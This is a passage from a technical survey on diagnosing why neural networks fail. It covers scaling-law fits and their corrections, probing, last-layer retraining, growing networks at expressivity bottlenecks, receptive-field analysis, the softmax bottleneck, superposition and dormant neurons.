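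Suppose an attribution method finds that the shape of the bill has no influence on a bird classifier, and suppose that the finding is accurate. If bill shape is useless for the task, nothing needs fixing. Otherwise there are four likely causes, and each predicts a different response when a developer doubles one quantity and holds the others fixed:

| Cause | Double the width | Double the data | Double the training time |
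|---|---|---|---|
| The network cannot represent the feature | Influence appears | Little change | Little change |
| The data do not teach the feature | Little change, or more overfitting | Influence appears if the new examples reward the feature | Little change, or more overfitting |
| Training stopped early | Influence may appear sooner | Little change for the same number of steps | Influence appears |
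| The network represents the feature but does not use it | Little change, or heavier use of a shortcut | Little change if the mix of examples stays the same | Little change |

These predictions follow from the definitions, but real experiments are harder to interpret. When a model sees each example only once, doubling the data also doubles the number of training steps, so any improvement could come from the extra data or the extra training. The developer can separate the two by repeating the old data for as many steps as the larger run. A wider network may also need a different learning rate, and if it trains badly at the old one, the developer could wrongly conclude that width doesn't help.

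Even a clean experiment leaves two of the causes hard to tell apart. On Waterbirds, larger models did worse on the rare groups, generic extra images did not help, and longer training had almost nothing left to correct. These results are equally consistent with a network that never learned to recognise the birds and with one that learned to recognise them but lets the background override the bird features. More pictures of waterbirds on land would help in both cases. But a developer who knew that the features were already there would need fewer pictures and could leave most of the network alone, so looking inside the network to check might be worth the effort.

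### How far loss curves and scaling laws go

Developers can make the other distinctions without an explanation method. If a network underfits, the developer can keep training it. Error that keeps falling points to optimisation error, while error that levels off well above what is achievable suggests too little capacity. If the network overfits, the problem is estimation. The developer can then train it on a quarter, a half and all of the data to see whether validation error is still falling as the dataset grows.

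Developers of language models make the same judgement with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from model size and training data. The best-known formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is now the number of parameters (another word for weights) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ corresponds to $L(f^*)$, the size term to approximation error, and the data term to estimation and optimisation error together. They fitted the formula to over 400 training runs and published $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

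For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size term is $406.4/(10^9)^{0.34}\approx 0.354$ and the data term is $410.7/(2\times10^{10})^{0.28}\approx 0.536$. Doubling the parameters multiplies the size term by $2^{-0.34}\approx 0.79$, which lowers the predicted loss by about 0.074. Doubling the data multiplies the data term by $2^{-0.28}\approx 0.82$, which lowers it by about 0.095. Either change roughly doubles the computation needed for training, so on these numbers the developer should add data.

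That advice did not survive a check of the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs by reading the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They found that rounding had distorted the published constants, especially $\beta$. The original fit also had an optimisation error of its own: the fitting procedure averaged errors over runs when it should have summed them, and this made it stop too soon. The three sets of constants give different answers for the same model:

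| Fit | Size term | Data term | Saved by doubling parameters | Saved by doubling data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 0.354 | 0.536 | 0.074 | 0.095 |
| 2022, before rounding | 0.360 | 0.477 | 0.075 | 0.086 |
| 2024 correction | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.077 | 0.080 |

With the corrected constants, the choice is nearly a tie. The uncertainty is also large, since Besiroglu and colleagues estimate $B$ at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Errors in $B$ and $\beta$ partly cancel, so the data term is less uncertain than $B$ alone, but a gap of 0.003 is still too small to act on.

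A more basic problem arises when a developer scales model size and data in step, as many do. If every run has $D=kN$ and the two exponents are equal, the formula becomes

$$L=E+\left(A+Bk^{-\alpha}\right)N^{-\alpha}$$

and the runs reveal only the sum in brackets. No amount of such data can show how much of the loss comes from size and how much from data. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that the split remains badly determined when the exponents are merely close, as they usually are.

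Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small language models. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to a grid of runs that varied model size and data independently predicted held-out runs better than fits to runs with a narrow range of tokens per parameter. On Wikipedia text, one set of runs implied that the best model size grows as the 0.36 power of computation, and the other implied the 0.68 power, so the diagnosis of too little capacity or too little data depended largely on which runs were used. These models had at most 77 million parameters, and on runs published by other groups, some with models above a billion parameters, the independent grids gave better predictions only about half the time. Kricheli and colleagues suggest splitting the runs between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter.

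Long extrapolations are riskier still. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of runs for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. Predictions from these alternatives differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss at larger scales. Predicting the effect of one doubling is a much shorter extrapolation, and a developer can often check it by training a small model.

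The formula also assumes that size and data contribute separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on a grid of 404 language-model runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two separate gains. To allow for this, they raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power $k$. On the largest runs, which they held out, this reduced the average error from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own grid, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the older one. If they are right about the interaction, part of the loss can't be attributed to too little capacity or too little data alone, so the two causes can't be separated exactly.

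A related law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) can help show whether training stopped too early. For models with unlimited data, it replaces the data term with one for training steps, $(S_c/S)^{\alpha_S}$. A large value of this term suggests that more steps would help, although the law fits poorly at the very start of training.

All these methods describe average loss. They can indicate that adding data would help more than adding parameters, but they cannot identify which examples to collect or which layer to widen. Layer-by-layer measures of capacity address the second question. These average-loss methods also cannot show whether the network already has the feature it needs.

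### Using probes to tell absent from unused

A probe for bill shape can help answer that last question. If the probe succeeds, the information is present but the network may not be using it. If it fails, the information may be absent, and the developer can go back to considering width, data and training time.

A probe's success is ambiguous, because a flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn the task itself from almost any detailed description of the input. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, or labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control version, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. The network could not have learned these random tags in training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the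 probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. For part-of-speech tagging, simple linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which is a good reason to prefer them.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because a control task forces a word such as "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, unlike anything in real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 94.28% on real tags and 74.48% on random ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite, possibly because activations often record which word is present, which makes random tags easy to look up. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly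 a probe can encode the labels, which accounts for effort as well as accuracy and needs less tuning.

Even a perfect probe would not show which information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects, comparing probes with patching, which replaces some activations with those from another image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A developer who relied on a probe in the middle layers would have concluded that the network lacked information at positions that affected its answer.

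Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests more directly whether a network uses a property. Researchers remove the directions a probe relies on from the network's activations and measure how its behaviour changes. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions, since removing any direction may do some damage. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

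The two tests work best together for choosing a remedy. If probe accuracy is high but deleting the feature has no effect, this indicates that the feature is present but unused, and the remedy is to make the network use it.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tried this remedy on networks that relied on shortcuts. They fitted a new final layer by logistic regression on each of ten random group-balanced subsets of the validation set, then averaged the weights. They added a penalty to favor dropping irrelevant features and tuned only its strength.

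A logistic regression that correctly predicts the answer from the last layer's inputs is a probe, and installing it as the new final layer repairs the network. It usually matters whether the network already uses the information a probe finds, but it matters much less here because the repair makes the network use it.

The results on four standard datasets, two of images and two of text, were strong. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with ordinary training on a group-balanced subset of the training data as a simple alternative:

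| Dataset and shortcut | Ordinary training | Balanced subset | Last layer retrained | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 89.1% | 92.9% | −3.9 points |
| CelebA: gender | 46.9% | 85.6% | 88.3% | −4.0 points |
| MultiNLI: negation words | 65.9% | 68.9% | 74.7% | −0.7 points |
| CivilComments: mentions of identity | 55.6% | not reported | 70.1% | −4.9 points |

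The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the CivilComments task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. The changes in average accuracy are for last-layer retraining relative to ordinary training. The losses occur because the model gives up a shortcut that usually works.

The balanced subset is a strong baseline, even though balancing the four Waterbirds groups leaves only 224 training images. A network trained on those images alone came within four points of last-layer retraining. Both methods started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and that pretraining probably accounts for much of their ability to recognise birds.

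An experiment with no rare examples in the training data gives better evidence that the features were already present. When the background matched the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their grey-background test. This test changes the input and uses no probe, so the higher accuracy can't be the result of a probe learning the task.

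Other experiments show the limits of the remedy. The probe had failed in only one digit-and-picture task, where the harder picture was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training images, the probe did almost as well as a network trained without the digits. With this small change in the data, a network of the same size learned the feature it had lacked, although it still did not use it.

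ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape, and retraining a network's last layer only partly corrects this. On images where shape and texture conflict, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer only reweights existing features, and it achieved about a fifth of the improvement that full training did, so most of the change needed new features. However, the fully trained network was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 60.3% compared with 65.1% for the network with the retrained layer.

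Later work has questioned why last-layer retraining helps. Some researchers had reported gains even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that refitting the layer helped in itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the balance of both sets while keeping the amount of data constant. On Waterbirds, for example, they compared ordinary training on all the data with ordinary training on 80% followed by last-layer retraining on the other 20%.

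Retraining the layer gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. When the two were equally balanced, it did no better than ordinary training. The two methods' results rose and fell together as the balance changed, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Hill and colleagues had expected a different explanation, that training squeezes each class's features together around the majority groups, but they found little sign of this within a normal training run.

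This weakens the diagnosis without refuting it. A developer who can balance the whole training set may get much the same result without needing to know where in the network the fault lies. The diagnosis matters when balanced data are scarce, because it implies that training one layer on a small amount of such data will be enough.

An extension called automatic feature reweighting (AFR) reduces the need for group labels. It retrains the last layer on ordinary held-out data but weights each example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct answer and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights depend on $\hat p$. Examples that the network gets wrong therefore count for more. Hill and colleagues argue that AFR works by balancing the groups indirectly, since many of the errors are in the rare groups. AFR combines a remedy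 suggested by looking inside the network with weights based only on the network's outputs.

### Attempts at a general test

Some researchers have looked for a signal that would separate these causes in any trained network. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's purview as the additional capacity it would need to handle an unfamiliar input. The researchers give the network an artificial label that combines several classes, then compute the gradient, which indicates how strongly the weights would have to change to fit that label. A large gradient suggests that the network's learned features cannot describe the input.

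An example from Lee and colleagues shows why the score would be a poor guide to network size. A network trained on the handwritten digits 0 and 6 has learned curves but no straight lines, so it cannot represent a 1 properly. A network with the same architecture that was also trained on the digit 7 can. The first network lacks data, but the method classes this as a lack of capacity. Lee and colleagues tested the score as a detector of unfamiliar, corrupted or deliberately misleading inputs, and it outperformed earlier methods. They did not use it to choose between a larger network and more data.

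Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) address the distinction explicitly in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*. They imagine a classifier with 95% accuracy that keeps failing on one small subgroup, even after retraining. The labels for that subgroup might be unreliable, the subgroup might differ from the training data, an important input might be missing, or the network might have merged cases that it needs to keep apart. They recommend checking the labels, measuring the missing input, and comparing the network with one that has a richer representation. The developer should blame the representation only if the failure persists after the first two checks and the richer representation fixes it. If the evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations, they recommend a verdict of "non-determined".

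Data insufficiency here means that the available observations are too poor to judge the representation by, as when a faulty sensor produces the errors. The term does not cover a training set from which the network could not learn the feature. A network that has seen too few ducks on land could therefore count as having an insufficient representation, even though the remedy is more photographs of ducks on land.

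Raynal and colleagues have not tested the framework. They propose a benchmark of cases whose true cause is known in advance, and they list results that would count against the framework. For example, its recommended experiments might distinguish the competing explanations no better than a generic request for more data.

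## Measuring where a network is too small

A developer who knows that a network lacks capacity may still not know which part to enlarge. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so researchers have looked for measurements that show which layer limits a network's performance. Some have enlarged or cut networks based on the results.

### The change a layer cannot make

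Ordinary training calculates how the loss would respond to each weight. Verbockhaven, Rudkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Tiny Networks*, start from the activations instead. Let $a(x)$ be the numbers that a layer computes for an example $x$ before applying its activation function. The change in those numbers that would lower the loss $\ell$ fastest is

$$v_{\text{goal}}(x)=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a(x)}$$

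Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, already yields this vector at every layer.

The layer may be unable to make that change. It computes $a(x)=W\,b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the output of the layer before. Adjusting the weights by $\delta W$ shifts $a(x)$ by $\delta W\,b(x)$, and the same $\delta W$ has to serve every example. With $n$ examples side by side as the columns of $B$ and $V_{\text{goal}}$, finding the best adjustment is a least-squares problem:

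$$\delta W^*=V_{\text{goal}}B^\top\left(BB^\top\right)^{+}$$

The plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when $BB^\top$ has none. What the layer cannot produce is the remainder, and its average squared size is the expressivity bottleneck $\Psi$:

$$V_{\text{rem}}=V_{\text{goal}}-\delta W^*B,\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{n}\left\|V_{\text{rem}}\right\|^2$$

This is the version that Verbockhaven and colleagues use to build new neurons. Their general definition also lets the weights of earlier layers change.

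A new neuron in the previous layer can supply part of the remainder. It reads that layer's inputs $c(x)$ through incoming weights $\alpha$ and passes the result on through outgoing weights $\omega$. For small signals the activation function is nearly linear, so the neuron shifts $a(x)$ by about $\omega\,\alpha^\top c(x)$. With the inputs as columns of $C$, let $S=\frac1n CC^\top$ and $N=\frac1n CV_{\text{rem}}^\top$. The singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts in order of size, then gives the best neurons:

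$$S^{-1/2}N=\sum_k\lambda_k u_k v_k^\top,\qquad \alpha_k=\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,S^{-1/2}u_k,\qquad \omega_k=\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_k$$

In a fully connected layer, adding neuron $k$ lowers the bottleneck by $\lambda_k^2$. Before adding the neurons, the researchers scale them by the factor that lowers the loss most.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$, and a hidden layer whose only neuron outputs $p$. If the desired change at the next layer is $2p+3q$, adjusting the existing weight can produce $2p$. The remainder is $3q$, and the bottleneck is 9. The formula gives one new neuron with $\lambda=3$, which takes $q$ as input and contributes $3q$, so the bottleneck falls to zero.

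If the desired change were the product $pq$, the formula would not indicate any neurons to add. The product has no correlation with $p$ or $q$ separately, so $N=0$ and every $\lambda_k$ is zero, even though the network lacks something. Verbockhaven and colleagues suggest adding random neurons in such cases. The formula can also indicate neurons that aren't needed. Noise in the labels enters the remainder and correlates by chance with the inputs, so some $\lambda_k$ will be positive even when the network is large enough. Verbockhaven and colleagues propose a significance test for this as future work.

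The bottleneck also depends on the network having some training loss left to reduce. The Waterbirds network fitted every training image, so its desired changes, and therefore its bottleneck, were probably close to zero even though it failed on the rare groups.

### Networks grown by this rule

Verbockhaven and colleagues tested their method, TINY, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They started with a very thin ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer image network, added neurons during training until it reached its standard width, and then trained it to convergence. The closest rival, GradMax, also chooses neurons that lower the loss quickly, but does not first subtract what the existing weights could do. The ranges cover two different intervals between additions:

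| Starting width | Thin network, never grown | GradMax | TINY | Full width from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 68.6% | 67.0–69.0% | 70.3–70.9% | 72.8% |
| 1/64 | 63.4% | 57.0–58.4% | 68.7–69.5% | 72.8% |

The grown networks finished 1.9 to 4.1 points behind an ordinary network of the same size, although the abstract describes these results as matching large networks. The large advantage over GradMax when starting from the thinnest network still suggests that subtracting the reachable part matters. However, the researchers fixed the final widths in advance, so the experiment tested how to set the new neurons' weights, not where to add them or when to stop.

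Douka, Verbockhaven and colleagues (2025), in *Growth strategies for arbitrary DAG neural architectures*, compared two ways of choosing where to grow a network. They grew networks to imitate a randomly generated network with 4,701 weights. One version tried every possible addition at each step, while the other considered only additions at the largest bottleneck. The bottleneck search reached the same loss with 23% less energy, so the largest bottleneck seems to be a reasonable place to grow. However, they did not test a search restricted to a random location, which would also have used less energy than trying every addition. Even the bottleneck search used 70% more energy than training the correct architecture from the start.

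A much larger test used recordings of electrical brain activity from people imagining movements. In *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth*, Mounir, Douka and colleagues (2026) used 34,596 training runs on twelve datasets to compare grown networks with versions that kept their designers' published widths. One network, ShallowFBCSPNet, gained 2.9 points when trained and tested within a single recording session, with 57% as many weights. Another, SCCNet, changed by at most 1.2 points. A third did worse by 3.6 to 7.3 points, but the growth software could not handle its original design, so the researchers grew a simplified version, which makes the comparison weak evidence about growth.

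Growth helped most in the network where the procedure most often added no neurons. At each opportunity, the procedure tried several scales for the proposed neurons, including zero. It selected zero 74.9% of the time for ShallowFBCSPNet, 3.5% for SCCNet and 0.7% for the third network. Mounir and colleagues suggest that this rate can indicate where growing a small network will work, but three networks, one of them without a fair comparison, are too few to establish that.

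The neurons themselves may not explain the gain. For ShallowFBCSPNet, the predicted benefit of a typical growth step was about one four-thousandth of the benefit of an ordinary epoch, and growth steps had no consistent effect on held-out loss. The median network stopped growing at 26 filters, compared with 40 in the published design. Mounir and colleagues doubt that the published width was simply too large for the data, because the grown networks had no advantage on the smallest training sets. But they did not test this directly by training a fixed network with 26 filters.

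Starting small and growing slowly also regularises a network. According to *When To Grow?* (2024), slow growth suited networks that were overfitting CIFAR images but lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where the networks were underfitting. A grown network can therefore outperform a fixed one even if the measurement that guided its growth was uninformative.

The same remainder can also determine when to grow a network. *CAGE-NAS* (Florido Gomez and Rivaud, 2026) trains a network while small weight changes can approximate the desired change in its output, and adds neurons when the remainder reaches half the size of the approximation. On an artificial regression task with a limit of 600 weights, the grown network had lower test error than over 99.8% of 76,646 alternative architectures in all four runs. Retraining the same architectures from scratch raised the average error from 0.0613 to 0.0700, so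 part of the benefit came from how the networks were trained rather than from their final widths.

Florido Gomez and Rivaud point out a limit to this test. Once a network has as many weights as the training set has output values, small weight changes may be able to produce any desired change. A small remainder then shows that the network can memorise the data, not that it has the right features. Their networks stayed below this threshold, with at most 600 weights for 1,024 examples. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds is far above it, with more than 20 million weights for 9,590 output values (4,795 training images times two classes).

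### Layers that add nothing

Most growth methods add neurons to existing layers, and relatively little work addresses depth, according to *Topological derivative approach for deep neural network architecture adaptation* (2025). Other research starts with a full-sized network and looks for layers that contribute nothing.

Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, measure how much of a layer's width the data occupy, which they call the layer's saturation. They take the smallest number of directions that account for a chosen share of the variance in the layer's outputs, usually 99%, and divide it by the layer's width. If 64 directions account for that share in a layer with 512 units, the layer's saturation is 12.5%.

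They compared saturation with the accuracy of probes that predicted the final answer from each layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the early layers had high saturation, and probe accuracy rose from one layer to the next. In the later layers, saturation was low and probe accuracy had stopped rising. They found the same pattern in VGG19, a nineteen-layer network, so they removed the low-saturation layers and retrained the rest. The network's accuracy rose from 86.63% to 89.35%, while the number of weights fell from 20.2 million to 2.4 million.

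Saturation is less helpful for finding a layer that is too narrow. Richter and colleagues recommend scaling the whole network until its average saturation is between 20% and 30%. They advise against adjusting single layers because skip connections and downsampling distort the individual scores. In their main example, a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes did slightly better at half its normal width and much worse at an eighth. Comparing the results at these three widths was enough to identify the best one without measuring saturation.

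The 99% threshold is also questionable, since a direction with little variance can still matter to the output. When the researchers kept only the main directions in another network, VGG13, using a 99% threshold, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The loss became undetectable only when they kept 99.6% of the variance, or 99.95% in VGG19.

The idle layers turned out to have a simple geometric cause. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the previous layer, so its view of the original image widens with depth. The width of that view, the receptive field $r_l$, follows the rule

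$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}g_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the window and $g_i$ is the step between windows in an earlier layer. Starting from a single pixel, three layers with windows of width 3 and steps of 1 see 3, 5 and then 7 pixels. After a downsampling layer with a step of 2, each further layer adds 4 pixels instead of 2.

Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, proposed that a layer becomes useless when the receptive field of its input already covers the whole image, because it has no new context to combine. In networks with several paths, the rule uses the smallest receptive field. Probes supported the rule in plain networks, networks with parallel paths and networks with skip connections, where accuracy stopped improving at about the predicted layer. The calculation needs only the architecture and the image size, so developers can do it before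 training. Interpretability helped to establish this general rule, but developers can use it without explaining their particular network.

The researchers tried two remedies on CIFAR-10. Replacing all the layers predicted to be idle with a simple output layer raised average accuracy in every network they tested and reduced computation. Removing two early downsampling steps, which slows the growth of the receptive field and makes the idle layers useful again, raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.61% to 91.95%, but increased the computation per image from 0.04 billion to 0.56 billion operations.

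CIFAR-10 is an easy case, because the designers of these networks had larger images in mind. Richter and Pal (2022), in *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*, applied the same analysis to networks at the image sizes for which they were designed. Every network they modified became more accurate on ImageNet, usually with the same number of weights. All of them also needed more computation, and EfficientNet, a family of networks in graded sizes, shows how much this matters:

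| Network | Accuracy | Billions of operations per image | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0, original | 77.1% | 0.42 | 5.3 |
| B0, shorter and wider | 78.3% | 0.72 | 5.5 |
| B1, original | 79.1% | 0.74 | 7.8 |
| B1, less downsampling | 80.6% | 1.67 | 7.8 |
| B3, original | 81.6% | 1.96 | 12 |

The modified networks are a good choice for a developer with limited memory, but the next standard size is better when computation is limited, since the original B1 beats the modified B0 with almost the same amount of computation. The changes also improved B3, B4 and B5, in which the analysis had found no idle layers. Richter and Pal attribute the smaller improvements there to the larger input images, but extra computation could explain part of the gain in every case. They did not compare their changes with a change elsewhere in the same network that added as much computation.

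### The output layer of a small language model

A language model can be too narrow at a point where no amount of extra depth will help. Its last layer converts an internal vector $h$ of $d$ numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary, by computing $Wh$ with one row $w_y$ of $W$ per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, so in context $c$

$$\log p(y\mid c)=w_y\cdot h_c-\log Z_c$$

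where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Arrange these values in a table with one row for each context and one column for each token. The table's rank, or the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, can be at most $d+1$. If the true probabilities form a table of higher rank, the model cannot reproduce them, however good its earlier layers are. Yang and colleagues described this limit, the softmax bottleneck, in 2018.

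The extreme case is $d=1$. If three tokens have the weights $-1$, $0$ and $1$, their scores are $-h$, $0$ and $h$. The middle token can't be the single most likely one in any context.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, studied this limit in Pythia, a family of models with public copies saved throughout training. Models with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. The 160-million-parameter model fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on a set of science questions. Around the same time, the singular values of the small models' output layers, which had been growing more equal, suddenly changed so that one dominated.

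Godey and colleagues tested the limit directly by freezing several pretrained models and training new output layers of restricted rank. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. They also estimated the rank of natural language from counts of five-token sequences. Using 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the approximation error, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

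These results are good evidence that a narrow output layer can limit a model, but weaker evidence that it caused the late decline, because the limit is there from the first training step, when the small models were still improving. The restricted layers also received vectors from models trained with wider layers, and a model trained with a narrow layer from the start might arrange its information differently.

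Godey and colleagues doubt that it would help to increase $d$ and save weights elsewhere, for instance by using fewer layers, because earlier research often found that depth is important for performance. They suggest replacing the softmax layer with a more expressive one, but they did not train a model with either change.

### Counting features in superposition

If each learned feature needed its own dimension, a developer could count the features a task requires, subtract the width of the layer and add the difference. Networks do not seem to work that way. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the theory, in which a layer's activation is a sum

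$$h=\sum_i f_i\,w_i$$

of feature values $f_i$ multiplied by their directions $w_i$.

Two features can share one dimension if they rarely occur together. Suppose their values are zero or positive and their directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h=f_1-f_2$. When only one feature is active, $\max(0,h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\max(0,-h)$ recovers $f_2$. Errors arise only when both are active, and they become negligible as the features become rarer. By contrast, a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

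The width a layer needs therefore depends on how later layers read it. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once. With more elaborate decoding, the required width grows only linearly, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 34 million features with 300 active at once, roughly the figures for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, the quadratic rule gives about 90,000 dimensions. The rule for more elaborate decoding gives roughly $300\times\ln(34{,}000{,}000/300)\approx 3{,}500$. Both figures ignore constant factors, but they differ 25-fold, which is too much for planning a network's width.

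It is possible to define how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and two features that share a dimension score ½ each. However, the formula requires the true directions, which are unknown in a trained network. Sparse autoencoders only estimate them, and the number of features they return depends partly on the dictionary size, which the researcher sets before training.

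The estimates can be too high or too low. An autoencoder may split one feature into several, which inflates the count. It may also miss most of the rare features, as Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data. Its features can also change from one training run to the next. Even a perfect count would cover only the features the network has already learned, but a developer wants to know about the ones it lacks.

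A layer also has to compute with the features it stores. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for some families of simple logical tasks, computing the answers needs more width than storing them. The network may still read overlapping features accurately enough, so a developer would need evidence that interference between particular features causes errors before treating superposition as a reason to widen the layer.

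### Neurons that stop working

A network can also run short of capacity because part of it has stopped contributing. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) learns from rewards, and its training targets keep changing as its behaviour changes. They score each neuron by its average absolute activation, divided by the mean of that quantity across its layer:

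$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a small threshold.

The share of dormant neurons rose during training across several algorithms and environments, and it rose more with more training updates per step of play. Targets that change during training seem to be a main cause. In a supervised test on CIFAR-10, dormancy increased when the researchers kept reshuffling the labels, but not when the labels stayed fixed. Dormant neurons mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not hurt the agent's performance.

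The remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes but the neurons can learn again. This reduced dormancy and improved performance on Atari games, especially with many updates per step, while the network stayed the same size. A developer who saw only the poor results might have widened the network instead.

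An improvement after recycling does not prove that dormant neurons had stopped the agent from learning. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) examined such explanations in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, where plasticity means a network's ability to keep learning from new information. They trained networks on a sequence of changing tasks, then measured plasticity directly by testing how well the networks could fit new targets. They compared the results with several internal measures, including weight size, the rank of the learned features and the number of inactive units.

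None of these measures explained plasticity consistently. Each could correlate with it positively in one setting and negatively, or not at all, in another. Networks often lost plasticity without having many inactive units. Lyle and colleagues found that plasticity was more closely connected to the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer and doesn't require identifying which neurons have failed, was among the most effective remedies they tried. It also improved agents on Atari games.

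## Architecture changes that followed from studying what a network computes

Methods that compute where to add neurons can only enlarge an existing design. Some faults require a new component or a different way of sampling the input. Several research teams have found such faults by studying what a trained network computes, and have then changed the design by hand. The explanation deserves more credit if it came before the change and if someone tested the change on its own.

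### Coarse sampling in AlexNet

In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Its first layer used filters 11 pixels wide that moved across the image in steps, or strides, of 4 pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined the first two layers with a deconvolutional network, which traces an activation back to the pixels that produced it. They kept one activation, set the rest of its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, has no exact inverse, so they recorded the position of each largest value and put it back there.

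The pictures suggested two faults. Most first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between. The second layer showed aliasing, meaning false patterns that come from sampling too sparsely, and Zeiler and Fergus blamed the stride of 4. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, when sampled every 4 pixels, give the same values as stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Sampling every 2 pixels preserves the 5-pixel spacing. Zeiler and Fergus therefore cut the filter width to 7 and the stride to 2.

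With the new design, the network's top prediction was wrong for 38.4% of validation images, down from 40.5%, and its top five predictions were all wrong for 16.5%, down from 18.1%. Training error fell by about as much, from 35.1% to 33.1%, which suggests that the new design fitted photographs better and did not merely overfit less.

Zeiler and Fergus say the pictures came before the change and suggested a specific setting. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) also credits the technique with suggesting the smaller filters. But Zeiler and Fergus changed the first layer's filter width and stride together, altered the second layer's stride, and replaced sparse connections in three later layers with dense ones. They report no run that changes only one of these. The new first layer also needs about 1.6 times as many multiplications, because the smaller stride gives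 it four times as many positions to compute, each with 40% as many weights.

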